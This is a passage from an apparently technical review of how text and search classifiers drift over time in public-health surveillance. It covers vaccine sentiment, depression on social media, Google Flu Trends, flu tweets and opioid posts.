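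The difference in class shares is another possible explanation. Conspiracy theories made up 9% of the Zika tweets, 51% of the COVID-19 tweets and 19% of the mpox tweets, because the researchers who built the datasets selected for them differently. A model trained on data where half the posts are positive will tend to flag too many posts when the share is lower, and a model trained on data where 9% are positive will tend to flag too few when it is higher. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

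### Large language models on posts they cannot have seen

A large language model can classify posts from written instructions alone, so it has no labelled training set that could go out of date. However, it may misread events and slang that appeared after its cutoff, the date at which its general training text ends. A good test would therefore use text written after the cutoff, but there is very little evidence from such tests for health text.

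Schlicht and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, on mpox tweets from 2022. They added this test because most of the models they tried, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had training text that ran to late 2023 and so covered all four epidemics. With a prompt that contained the full definition of a conspiracy theory, ChatGPT-3.5 had an F1 of 68.9. GPT-4o scored 70.0 and Llama 3 scored 72.9, while RoBERTa scored 66.1 after training on mpox tweets and 63.4 after training on earlier epidemics.

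On this test, an LLM classifying posts from after its training cutoff scored about five points higher than a fine-tuned model that was also tested on posts later than its training data. The margin is uncertain because the mpox data contain only 252 conspiracy tweets and rewording GPT-4o's prompt moved its F1 between 66.9 and 71.7. Mpox was also a known disease long before 2021, so ChatGPT-3.5's training data probably included text about it. Because the test compares different models, it doesn't measure how much accuracy ChatGPT-3.5 itself lost. Measuring that would require the same model to classify similar posts from before and after its cutoff.

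One comparable result comes from clinical notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes an LLM system for detecting side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It processed 884 notes between May and July 2025, nearly as soon as clinicians had written them, so the notes cannot have been in its training data. Its F1 was 0.76, lower than on older notes. The developers had expected a fall and attribute it to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. Systems also tend to score better on the notes used to develop them, so drift may not explain the whole fall.

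Other studies of LLMs on health posts do not test for drift. *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to label vaccine posts from 2013 to 2022 and checked it against 500 hand-labelled ones, but all the posts are older than the model. *Use of large language models as a scalable approach* (Espinosa and Salathé, 2024) compared several LLMs with experts on 1,000 vaccine tweets from December 2019 to March 2022. Averaged over the whole period, the best models, given a few labelled examples in the prompt, did better than crowd workers or a word-list method.

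*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* (Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found poor agreement (kappa below 0.5) between ChatGPT-4 and human coders on the sentiment of Australian posts and news about COVID-19 measures. All the texts came from nine weeks in the summer of 2022–23, so the study cannot show whether agreement declined over time. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are much more capable, but nobody appears to have compared their accuracy on earlier and later health posts in a published study.

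### What a loss of accuracy leaves open

A lower score on later text can come from any kind of drift or from the labels. Some test designs rule out one cause. *It's about Time* also tried chronological splits that kept the class shares equal. On two rumour datasets, these gave about the same scores as ordinary chronological splits, which suggests that label shift explained little of the loss there. For hospital data, Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, recommend tracking three things separately over time: how common the outcome is, how the recorded features are distributed, and how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome. The last of these can change, as with HIV infection, which strongly predicted early death in the 1980s but is now closer to a chronic condition.

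Paiva and colleagues worked with structured records. Applying their approach to text would require labels from every period and an analysis of single words or topics, because hardly any post occurs twice. The labels may also drift, and several annotators labelled the Melbourne notes over a number of years.

F1 also does not give the effect on a trend, as the previous section showed with invented numbers. The published precision and sensitivity do, for the test data. The number of correct flags equals the number of true cases times sensitivity, and it also equals the number of flagged texts times precision. Therefore

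flagged texts / true cases = sensitivity / precision.

If precision and sensitivity are equal, the count is right. Rozova and colleagues rely on this when they say that surveillance only needs the two to be balanced, because the overall trend matters more than individual patients. The next table applies the formula to results from Chen and colleagues and from Schlicht and colleagues. The fourth and fifth rows are for the language model's own classifications, before the final classifier corrects them.

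| Test | F1 | Texts flagged per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, full system, first hospital, 2012–2017 | 0.83 | 97 |
| Self-harm, full system, first hospital, 2018–2022 | 0.82 | 94 |
| Self-harm, full system, third hospital, 2019–2022 | 0.77 | 119 |
| Self-harm, language model alone, regional hospital, 2012–2017 | 0.62 | 207 |
| Self-harm, language model alone, regional hospital, 2018–2022 | 0.64 | 185 |
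| Mpox conspiracy theories, RoBERTa trained on mpox | 0.66 | 85 |
| Mpox conspiracy theories, RoBERTa trained on three earlier epidemics | 0.63 | 125 |

At the regional hospital, the language model's F1 rose over time, but the trend it measured was still wrong. The true share of self-harm notes fell 3%, from 1.68% to 1.63%, while the share the model flagged fell 13%, from 3.5% to 3.0%. Chen and colleagues had already judged that the model raised too many false alarms to be used directly for surveillance. At the first hospital, the true share rose 11% and the share measured by the full system rose 7%, a difference within the uncertainty of the estimates. In the mpox test, the F1 scores of the two versions of RoBERTa differ by less than three points, but one version counts 15% too few conspiracy theories and the other 25% too many.

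These ratios depend on the share of positive cases, which is often far higher in test sets than in a real stream. In the mpox data, where 19% of the tweets were conspiracy theories, the RoBERTa model trained only on COVID-19 tweets wrongly flagged 22% of the ordinary posts. In total, it produced 164 flags per 100 true cases. Schlicht and colleagues also labelled 100 of the mpox tweets that their selection had discarded and found 6 conspiracy theories. At a share of 6%, the same error rates would produce more than 400 flags per 100 true cases.

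## Two trend studies replayed: vaccine sentiment and depression

Two studies tested how drift affects the measured trend by estimating it several times from the same posts, changing one thing about the classifier each time. Müller and Salathé varied the date of the training tweets in their study of attitudes to vaccines. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, varied the words that a depression classifier could use. The trends differed in both studies, and the depression estimates sometimes differed even in whether they rose or fell.

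### A vaccine study with an ageing classifier

Müller and Salathé split their 11,893 labelled tweets into 13 periods of 90 days and drew 550 from each at random, 400 for training and 150 for evaluation. They trained each model on four consecutive periods, a total of 1,600 tweets over 360 days, and scored it on the evaluation tweets from the last of those periods and from every later period. They repeated this 50 times with new draws, for both FastText and BERT.

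(The dates in the paper do not quite fit together. Thirteen periods of 90 days need 1,170 days, but the methods section dates the labelled tweets from February 2018 to November 2020, about 1,010 days.)

Every model was trained on the same number of tweets, so an old model could not score worse because it had less training data. The 50 repeats show how much the scores vary with the random choice of tweets. They do not measure the effect of labelling errors, because every sample comes from the same labelled pool. Some classes in the pool are also small. At the overall class shares, an evaluation set of 150 tweets has only about 27 negative ones.

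### An uneven loss of accuracy

The oldest FastText model had a macro-F1 of 0.42 on tweets from the end of its own training window. Later models started at about 0.50, with a peak in autumn 2019 and an abrupt drop in January 2020. Müller and Salathé also plotted each model's score relative to its own first score, to separate ageing from these differences in starting point. The oldest model soon lost 5% to 10%, returned to its starting level in autumn 2019, and fell to about 20% below it in early 2020. Some models scored 5% higher in autumn 2019 than when they were new. Most of the total loss came within ten months.

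Anyone auditing the 2018 model in autumn 2019 would therefore have found nothing wrong, a few months before its worst decline. Newly trained models also scored best that autumn, so the tweets from then seem to have been unusually easy to classify.

The 20% loss is relative, so a score of 0.42 falls to about 0.34. Assigning the three labels at random in their true proportions would score 0.33, because the precision and sensitivity for each class would both equal its share, and the three shares average one third. By early 2020 the oldest FastText model was therefore hardly better than guessing. The BERT models scored higher throughout but lost about the same fraction, with similar ups and downs, so earlier training on general English did not prevent the decline.

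Nearly all the performance loss was in the negative class. Scores for positive and neutral tweets did not drift significantly. Müller and Salathé suggest that anti-vaccine arguments may change faster than pro-vaccine ones, or that the negative class may be harder to learn because it supplies only about 290 of every 1,600 training tweets. With so few examples, the training data cover only some of the arguments in circulation, and the model misclassifies the others as soon as they become common.

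Later work supports the idea that the arguments themselves changed. In *How COVID-19 Has Impacted the Anti-vaccine Discourse*, Poddar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) classified the concerns in anti-vaccine tweets from January 2018 to January 2023. The concerns became more varied during the pandemic, and people began to apply worries about COVID-19 vaccines to other vaccines. This evidence also comes from a classifier, but one would expect a wider range of concerns if the negative class was the one that drifted.

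To look for the drift in the texts, Müller and Salathé used a BERT model with no training on their data to turn each tweet into a list of 1,024 numbers. They averaged the lists in each training window and measured how closely the averages from different windows pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity). Windows further apart in time were less alike. Those from February 2019 to February 2020 resembled one another more than they resembled the windows from 2018 or mid-2020, and most of the change came from the neutral and negative tweets. This fits the accuracy curves, which were fairly level in 2019 and fell in 2018 and 2020.

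The match is suggestive, but it rests on a few windows compared by eye. Neighbouring windows share three of their four periods, which explains some of their similarity. The measure also uses only the text, so it cannot detect real drift.

Two further experiments varied the training data for FastText. Scores were lower with fewer training tweets, and the drift was barely visible at 400 tweets, where the models had little accuracy to lose. When the 800 training tweets came from the most recent 180 days instead of 360, the models sometimes started slightly better and then lost accuracy slightly faster.

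Müller and Salathé cite a contrasting study of Italian vaccine tweets from September 2016 to January 2017, in which retraining before specific events brought no substantial improvement. That study covered only five months and added 60 newly labelled tweets, so it may have been too small to detect drift.

### A gap of 0.3 in the sentiment index

In the last experiment, Müller and Salathé ran a model from August 2018, unchanged, on the following two years of tweets. They compared the trend in its weekly sentiment index (positive share minus negative share) with that of a model they retrained every 90 days.

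With FastText, the frozen model's index rose slightly until 2019 and then stayed level. The retrained models' index began to fall in mid-2019 and fell further in 2020. By the end of the period, the frozen model's index was 0.3 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching 15% of all tweets from positive to negative, or 30% from neutral to negative, would produce a gap of that size. The gap is also slightly larger than the index of the whole labelled sample, which is 0.46 − 0.18 = 0.28.

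The gap between the two BERT series was smaller. The frozen BERT model followed the first drop in 2019 and diverged only afterwards. The frozen and retrained models also differed in the height of their short positive and negative spikes, which matters to a health department that uses such an index to spot sudden reactions to news.

The direction of the gap is consistent with the class scores. If the old model failed to recognise new kinds of negative tweet, it would have labelled them neutral or positive, which would have kept the index higher. Missing those tweets would be a fall in sensitivity, as in the earlier arithmetic.

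### Whether the retrained model was right

The conclusion that the frozen model missed a real decline uses the retrained model as the reference, and there are several reasons to doubt that the retrained model is good enough for this. Müller and Salathé themselves call the BERT models mediocre and ask for further studies to confirm the trend.

Errors at a constant rate also make a real change look smaller, and the August 2018 model was weak from the start. Part of the gap between the two FastText lines may therefore come from that model's initial weakness rather than its ageing. The smaller gap for BERT, which was more accurate at every date, is consistent with this. If this explanation is right, the retrained models also understated the decline, and actual sentiment may have fallen further than either line shows.

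Retraining the model every 90 days also changes how the index is measured. A weak classifier's output depends heavily on how common each class was in its training data, so it follows the mix of labels in the latest training window. In this study, that dependence probably moved the index in the right direction, provided that the annotators applied the same standard throughout.

Annotators may not have judged tweets the same way throughout. Across all 44,843 judgements, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30, and agreement fell again in 2020. If annotators in the pandemic read ambiguous tweets more negatively than they had in 2018, the old model's score would have dropped and the retrained index would have fallen without any change in opinion. If the tweets that Müller and Salathé excluded for low agreement were more common in 2020, the remaining sample represents the tweet stream less well in the period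 that matters most.

The researchers also had some stake in the result. In his doctoral thesis, *On the use of applied machine learning and digital infrastructure*, Müller (2021) presents the drift study as further support for Crowdbreaks, the researchers' own platform for continuous labelling and retraining.

The labelled tweets are a random sample of the stream, so their class shares in each period estimate sentiment without a classifier. Müller and Salathé used these shares only to test whether class imbalance could explain the accuracy scores, and noted that the classes were most unequal at the start and became steadily more balanced. Over the whole sample, positive tweets are the largest class and negative tweets the smallest, so the growing balance most likely means that the gap between them narrowed and the index fell.

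The direct estimate would have been precise enough to resolve the gap of 0.3. If the 11,893 tweets were spread evenly, each period would have about 915, and at the overall class shares the index for one period would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. Biased labels could still distort the estimate. Müller and Salathé published their data and code, so the calculation needs no new labelling.

The comparison would still not be exact. The labelled sample leaves out exact duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words, while 69% of the collection are retweets. If the weekly index covers the whole collection, a hostile tweet with 10,000 retweets counts about 10,000 times in the trend and at most once in the sample. The balance in the sample also shifted steadily from the start, while the retrained FastText index did not start falling until mid-2019. The sample therefore supports a decline in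 sentiment, but not necessarily one that began in mid-2019.

Evidence from elsewhere is less decisive. Bonnevie and four colleagues collected tweets opposing vaccines and had people sort them into themes. Opposition was 80% higher in the four months from mid-February 2020 than in the previous four months. The retrained index fell furthest during the later period. However, if the 80% refers to the number of posts, it does not show that the balance of opinion changed, because vaccine tweets of every kind may have risen sharply when the pandemic began.

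### Words that changed their company

Harrigian and Dredze began with conflicting published results. One classifier estimated that depression among Reddit users rose by more than 50% after the pandemic began, while an analysis of topics in three Reddit mental health forums suggested the opposite. Some studies of Google searches found more anxiety than expected, and others found stable levels. Harrigian and Dredze suspected that changes in how people used words explained part of the disagreement.

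They found such changes in words that had once been more common among depressed users. The word "suicide" spiked in August 2019 because people were discussing the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In March 2020 "panic" was often about toilet paper, "eviction" about moratoriums and "vulnerable" about people at medical risk. A classifier that learned these words as signs of depression in 2014 would have given them the same weight in 2020.

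To find these words without reading the posts, they used a method from Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*. It works in three steps. The analyst first trains word embeddings separately on the texts of each period. An embedding is a list of numbers for each word, learned so that words found in similar contexts have similar lists. For a given word, the analyst then finds the *k* words with the closest lists in each period, which are its neighbours. The last step is to count how many neighbours the two periods have in common:

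S(word) = |N₁(word) ∩ N₂(word)| / *k*

N₁ and N₂ are the sets of *k* nearest neighbours in the two periods, and the bars mean the number of words in the overlap. Harrigian and Dredze set *k* at 500, so a word that keeps 150 of its 500 neighbours has a semantic stability of 0.30. A score of 1 means all the neighbours are the same, and 0 means none are. Setting *k* at 250 or 1,000 instead made no significant difference to their results.

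Some of the neighbours they list for words with low stability on Reddit, and for "doctors" on Twitter, show what the measure picks up.

| Word | Neighbours in 2019 | Neighbours in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| panic | rage, despair, dread | toilet paper, virus, shutdowns |
| cuts | rips, jumps, bumps | subsidies, budgets, deductions |
| isolated | detached, unstable, absent | quarantined, infectious, separated |
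| strain | stress, medication, nausea | infections, mutation, outbreak |
| doctors | psychiatrists, malpractice, counseling | epidemiologists, masks, frontliners |

The usual alternative is to rotate one set of embeddings to match the other as closely as possible and then measure how far each word has moved. Gonen and colleagues object that the rotation minimises the movement of every word, including the words that have changed. It also gives different lists of changed words when the analyst retrains the embeddings on the same texts. In their tests on tweets split by the author's age, gender or occupation, or by date, the neighbour method gave much more consistent lists.

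The evidence on accuracy, as opposed to consistency, is thin. It comes from two benchmarks of human judgements, each with only 22 German words. On the benchmark comparing general with specialist language, the neighbour method matched the human ranking better than the rotation method did (a rank correlation of 0.86 against 0.80). On the benchmark for change over time, which is the relevant case for surveillance, the neighbour method did worse (0.59 against 0.81), although the two scored about the same on a second measure. Gonen and colleagues describe the words their method finds as candidates for a person to check.

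The score also does not directly measure real drift. "Doctors" still means doctors, and its neighbours changed because people were talking about doctors in a new context. But a classifier that only counts words ignores context, so a word that used to appear with personal illness and now appears with hospital news is different evidence about its author, even if its meaning has not changed. New words such as "covid" get no score, because the comparison needs words that are common in both periods.

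### Choosing features by their stability

Harrigian and Dredze then used the scores to choose the classifier's vocabulary. They ranked the full vocabulary by stability, kept the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and trained a new classifier at each size. Each classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights for everything a user has posted.

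The researchers had four sets of labelled users, two from Twitter and two from Reddit. Three sets count users as having depression if they made a statement such as a mention of their own diagnosis, and the fourth if they wrote original posts in Reddit's depression forum. The researchers removed posts with explicit mental health terms from the training data to make the classifiers learn from more general language. This probably makes a classifier more robust, but it also makes it depend on indirect clues, which can go out of date.

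Before turning to trends, they tested whether stable vocabularies help on later text. On one Twitter dataset, a classifier trained on posts from 2012–2013 had an F1 of 0.70 on posts from 2015–2016. Dropping words that were rare in the later period raised this to 0.775, and keeping only the most stable words raised it to 0.783, so the much simpler rare-word filter achieved most of the gain. With training posts from 2012–2014, all the methods scored about 0.79 on the same later posts. On Reddit, where language changed less, the choice of method rarely changed F1 by more than 0.01. These scores are for each method's best vocabulary size, which favors methods that have a size to choose.

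### The same F1 and different trends

For the trend experiment, Harrigian and Dredze trained classifiers on each full labelled dataset and applied them to unlabelled posts by 25,379 Twitter users and 40,671 Reddit users. They compared March to June 2019 with the same months of 2020 to cancel out seasonal differences. They counted a user as depressed if the classifier's predicted probability was above 0.5, and measured the change in the share of such users. Within each dataset, they varied only the vocabulary.

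On held-out users from the labelled datasets, F1 was almost the same for every vocabulary that kept at least 40% of the words, but the estimated change in depression varied with the vocabulary. For some datasets the estimates differed a little but led to the same conclusion, while for others estimated depression rose with one vocabulary and fell with another. On one Twitter dataset the highest and lowest estimates were nearly 10% apart. This presumably means percentage points of users, since the researchers subtracted one year's share from the other's.

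The historical F1 could hardly have revealed the drift, because the held-out users came from the same years as the training users, and three of the four datasets end before 2019. The test was in effect a random split, which hides drift. Most trend studies report this score, however, and a researcher who used it to choose among these classifiers would have had no reason to prefer one classifier's trend to another's.

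The spread depended partly on which words were left out, not just how many. For three of the four datasets, keeping only stable words tended to make the estimated change smaller, as one would expect if words like "isolated" and "panic" had pushed ordinary users over the threshold in 2020. Classifiers that used randomly selected words performed worse, but their estimates were closer to the full-vocabulary estimate than those from other ways of choosing features.

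The smaller estimates are not necessarily better. A person who wrote "isolated" in April 2020 may have been both in quarantine and lonely, and a classifier that cannot use the word loses that signal along with the noise. Vocabularies chosen by criteria other than stability also shifted the estimates, so semantic change cannot be the only cause. In slides for the study, Harrigian and Dredze say they do not claim that depression rose or fell, or that the neighbour method is the best remedy.

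The labels are also a weakness, because the dataset treats a diagnosis of depression as permanent, while a person who announced one in 2013 may have recovered by 2016. Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined this in *Then and Now* by collecting newer tweets, up to 2021, from users in one of the Twitter datasets. They trained a separate classifier for each of three three-year periods and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random user with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a random control user.

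Classifiers trained and tested on tweets from the same period had an AUC of 0.71 for 2012–2015, when users had disclosed their diagnoses, and 0.66 and 0.68 for the two later periods. Part of the drop may be because the diagnosis labels had become outdated. On tweets from 2018–2021, classifiers trained on 2012–2015 tweets did as well as those trained on tweets from 2018–2021 (0.69 and 0.68), although the newer data included only 172 control users.

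This is consistent with the unstable trends, because AUC depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks people. If pandemic vocabulary raised everybody's score by a similar amount, the ranking and the AUC would barely change, but more people would cross the threshold of 0.5 and the measured share of depressed users would rise.

### What each design can establish

Müller and Salathé had human labels for every period, so they could show when accuracy fell and in which class. Harrigian and Dredze had no labels for 2019 or 2020 on the users whose trend they estimated, so they could show how much the estimate depended on an arbitrary modelling choice, but not which estimate was closest to the truth. However, their design needs no new annotation, and they recommend that other researchers run a similar analysis on their own trends.

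Neither pair of estimates could be checked against a measured true trend, but a disagreement still sets a minimum on the error. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.3, at least one is wrong by 0.15 or more. Two of the depression estimates are nearly 10 points apart, so at least one must be off by almost 5 points. Agreement would have shown much less about the error, because classifiers trained on the same old posts can all be wrong in the same direction.

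For vaccine sentiment, the human labels indicate that the frozen model was further from the truth, though they don't show how accurate the retrained model was. For depression, there is no comparable independent check. Surveys and death records did not agree either. In a US government survey early in the pandemic, 10.7% of respondents reported thoughts of suicide in the previous 30 days, about twice the expected rate, yet later data suggested that suicide rates had stayed stable or fallen. A real test would need the same social media users to answer a standard depression questionnaire in both years.

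## Surveillance systems observed in use

Unlike the subjects of the two replayed studies, influenza has an official record against which estimates can be checked. Each week, thousands of US clinics report what share of their visits were for influenza-like illness, roughly fever with a cough or sore throat, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the figures. Several systems have estimated flu from online text while the CDC was publishing this series, so outsiders could see when the estimates diverged from it and by how much.

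The best documented system is Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015. It was a regression on search volumes, not a text classifier, but it estimated flu activity from what people typed, using a rule learned from earlier years, and it ran long enough for that rule's failure to become publicly known.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) selected searches by how well their frequency matched the CDC's flu figures, without labelling any as coming from ill or healthy people. They counted how often Americans had entered each of the 50 million most common queries in each week from 2003 on, and divided by all searches in the same place. They then tested how well each query alone would have reproduced the CDC's figures in nine regions, ranked the queries by average correlation, and summed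 them one by one from the top. The first 45 gave the best fit to held-out weeks. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season.

The final model had one explanatory variable, the combined share of those 45 queries among all searches:

logit(share of visits) = α × logit(share of searches) + error,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a single number for the whole country. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted it to 128 weeks in nine regions and tested it on 42 later weeks, where the average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. That was a temporal split, and the model passed it easily. Both periods contained only ordinary winter flu, however, so the test could not show how the model would handle anything else.

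Google Flu Trends estimates lagged by about a day, while the CDC's took one to two weeks. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that searches by worried healthy people, or a recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause false alerts.

### A missed wave and an inflated peak

A new H1N1 flu virus reached the United States in spring 2009, out of season, and the model hardly detected it. In New York City, flu-like illness rose to 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

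*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, traced part of the failure to particular queries. Searches for flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and for the symptoms of those complications made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic people made fewer of these searches for each flu visit, though searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. Google's September 2009 revision used about 160 queries and data from the first months of the pandemic. It cut the share of searches related to complications to 17% and raised the share for flu symptoms from 8% to 69%.

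The revised model followed the autumn wave well, but its estimates were too high in the winter of 2012/13. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared ten seasons of estimates with official data. The table gives their national figures. Excess illness is the share of visits above the normal seasonal baseline, summed over the weeks of the epidemic, and R² is the square of the correlation.

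| Period | Model | Official peak | Estimated peak | Estimated / official excess illness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012/13 | Revised | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 | 0.90 |

The R² is at least 0.90 in every row, including the wave that the model missed and the one that it overestimated. It also depends heavily on which weeks the analyst includes. For the spring wave, Olson and colleagues' R² implies a correlation of 0.95, but Cook and colleagues reported only 0.29 from the same two sources. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention around the start of May. This probably explains most of the difference, because officially reported illness spiked in those weeks.

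### How a high correlation can hide a growing bias

Correlation doesn't depend on the levels of two series or the size of their swings. Suppose flu is equally common in three successive winters, but people search or post about it more each year.

| Winter | Official share of visits (%), five readings | Estimated share (%) | Correlation within the winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 1.00 |
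| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 2.6, 5.2, 7.8, 5.2, 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 6.4, 3.2 | 1.00 |

The correlation over all 15 readings is still 0.90, even though a health department that looked only at the estimates would conclude that flu had become 60% worse in two years. The seasonal swing is so much larger than the drift that it dominates the correlation, as it would for any strongly seasonal subject. Olson and colleagues recommend comparing the start, peak and total size of each epidemic instead. The slope of one series against the other would also have revealed the problem. It was 1.91 in 2012/13, whereas a slope of 1 would have meant that the two moved by equal amounts.

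### Media coverage, search changes and overfitting

Google's engineers blamed the 2012/13 error on heavy news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer et al. (2014) doubted that this fully explained the error, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 and the revised model had handled earlier panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009.

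The second argument is weaker than it looks because Google had fitted the revised model to data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu pandemic, so only the autumn of 2009 tested it on new data.

Lazer and his co-authors thought that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Either change could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The run of high estimates also began two months after the first change, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 queries and nobody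 outside the company could rerun the model without the suspect ones.

Overfitting is the third possible explanation. With 50 million queries and 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match flu by chance, as the basketball searches did. Lazer and his co-authors called the original version part flu detector and part winter detector. Overfitting explains well why the model missed an epidemic in May, but it explains less well an estimate far above the official peak in an ordinary flu season.

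### Later reassessments

Google revised the Flu Trends model again in August 2013 and August 2014, and closed the service in August 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that its reputation is worse than it deserves. Critics had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, but because clinics report late, officials at the time had only provisional figures, which had errors of their own. Kandula and Shaman measured both the estimates and the provisional figures against the final ones. Excluding 2012/13, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. In 2012/13 it was 33 times as large. The 2014 revision was not markedly better than earlier versions.

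Correcting Google's flu estimates with a regression on the latest official figures and the latest Google estimates, refitted each week, cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the provisional official data. The correction works because the errors persist, so a model that was far too high last week will probably be too high this week. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reached a similar result with a constantly updated model, in which adding Google's data cut the error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period.

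Search data were therefore still informative in the years when the published estimates were poor. The estimates were poor because the rule stayed the same between occasional revisions, even though official data that could have corrected it arrived every week.

### What carries over to text classifiers

Searches for bronchitis in 2009 are comparable to the word "isolated" in 2020, because in both cases the relationship between the words and illness changed. Changes to a search box are similar to changes in what a social media platform shows people and encourages them to post. Like the 2008 model, a classifier can pass a test on a later season that happens to resemble the earlier ones.

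Unlike a text classifier, Google's model predicted doctor visits directly from search volume, with no classification step whose sensitivity or specificity anyone could check. A person reading a post can usually tell whether the writer is ill, but a search for "fever" doesn't show whether the searcher is. Researchers can therefore label posts by reading them and train a classifier on the text alone. The classifiers in *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* learned from the content of messages rather than from past flu figures, which avoids selecting terms, such as those about basketball, that merely follow the same seasonal pattern as flu.

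Researchers can correct flu estimates against an official series within weeks, but there is no comparable series for attitudes to vaccines, so a sentiment index can drift for years before anyone notices.

### Tweets beside official flu figures

In *Lightweight methods to estimate influenza rates and alcohol sales volume*, Culotta applied the kind of regression Google used to keywords in 570 million tweets from September 2009 to May 2010, fitting it on the first 20 weeks and testing it on the next 16. The frequency of tweets containing both "flu" and "vaccine", excluding any that mentioned swine flu or H1N1, had a correlation with the CDC's flu figures of 0.97 in the fitting weeks and −0.3 in the test weeks, presumably because vaccination campaigns and illness peaked together in autumn and then diverged. The correlation for "fever" fell from 0.86 to −0.77, partly because of jokes about "Bieber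 fever", named after the singer Justin Bieber.

Culotta then trained a classifier on 206 labelled tweets to keep only reports of symptoms. The classifier removed a quarter of 992,735 matching tweets, but the correlation in the later weeks was about 0.95 with or without it. Such a filter protects against bursts of news, so it does little for the correlation in a season without one. Its benefit appeared only when Culotta simulated false alarms, where it cut the error by more than half.

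Huang, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Patterns of Influenza Vaccination in Social Media*, classified about a million tweets from three flu seasons, 2013 to 2016, by whether the writer had received or intended to receive a flu vaccine. The monthly count of accepted tweets had a correlation of 0.903 with the CDC's figures for adult vaccination. The rejected tweets, which included news and general chatter about flu vaccines, had a correlation of 0.816, and the difference was not statistically significant. Americans get and discuss flu shots in autumn, so nearly any tweets on the subject will correlate with the official series, whether or not the classifier accepts them. The weekly counts distinguished the two groups better, because the rejected tweets had many spikes outside the season and the accepted tweets had few.

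The study also does not explain why the classifier flagged far fewer tweets than its reported performance implies. Annotators marked 67.2% of a random sample of 10,000 tweets as reporting or intending vaccination. With the reported precision of 0.84 and sensitivity of 0.80, the classifier should have flagged about 64% of all tweets, but it flagged 30.5%. The sample may not have been representative, or one of the figures may be a misprint. The correlation could not have revealed this discrepancy, because Huang and colleagues standardised both series before comparing them.

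### Do ill people post about it?

A population-level correlation between posts and illness does not show that the people posting are the people who are ill. Daughton (2020), in *Comparison of Social Media, Syndromic Surveillance, and Microbiologic Acute Respiratory Infection Data*, tested this in individual volunteers, who reported symptoms in surveys, sent in nasal swabs when ill and shared their Twitter names. Of 396 volunteers, 81 had usable tweets and had returned surveys both with and without symptoms. They posted 51,141 tweets during the study, of which 26 seemed to describe a cold or flu. Only two of those 26 fell within the week before or after a survey that reported symptoms. Models based on the topics of a person's tweets could not distinguish ill weeks from well ones (AUC 0.51, where 0.5 is chance).

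The group was small, and its members tweeted about science and health more than random users did. Even so, if very few ill people post, the measured series depends on their habits, and a modest change in how readily people mention a cold could affect it more than a real change in the number of colds.

The clinic figures have a similar weakness. They count people who go to a doctor, and Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild illness went more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic. Flu-like illness is also not always flu, so Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, compared Google's estimates with laboratory surveillance of the virus.

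### Opioid posts and overdose deaths

In *Monitoring Opioid-Related Social Media Chatter Using Natural Language Processing*, Sidorov, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 5,000 labelled Reddit posts and applied it to 74,975 others from 2018 to 2023. Posts about misuse, by the writer or someone else, had a correlation of 0.854 with CDC death records. They conclude that Reddit discussion closely tracks mortality and sometimes changes before it does.

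Between May 2020 and March 2023, misuse posts rose by 213%, from 750 to 2,345, while deaths rose by 88%, from 58,640 to 110,084. The number of posts per 1,000 deaths rose from about 13 to 21. Estimating deaths in March 2023 from posts at the May 2020 ratio would have given a figure about two thirds too high.

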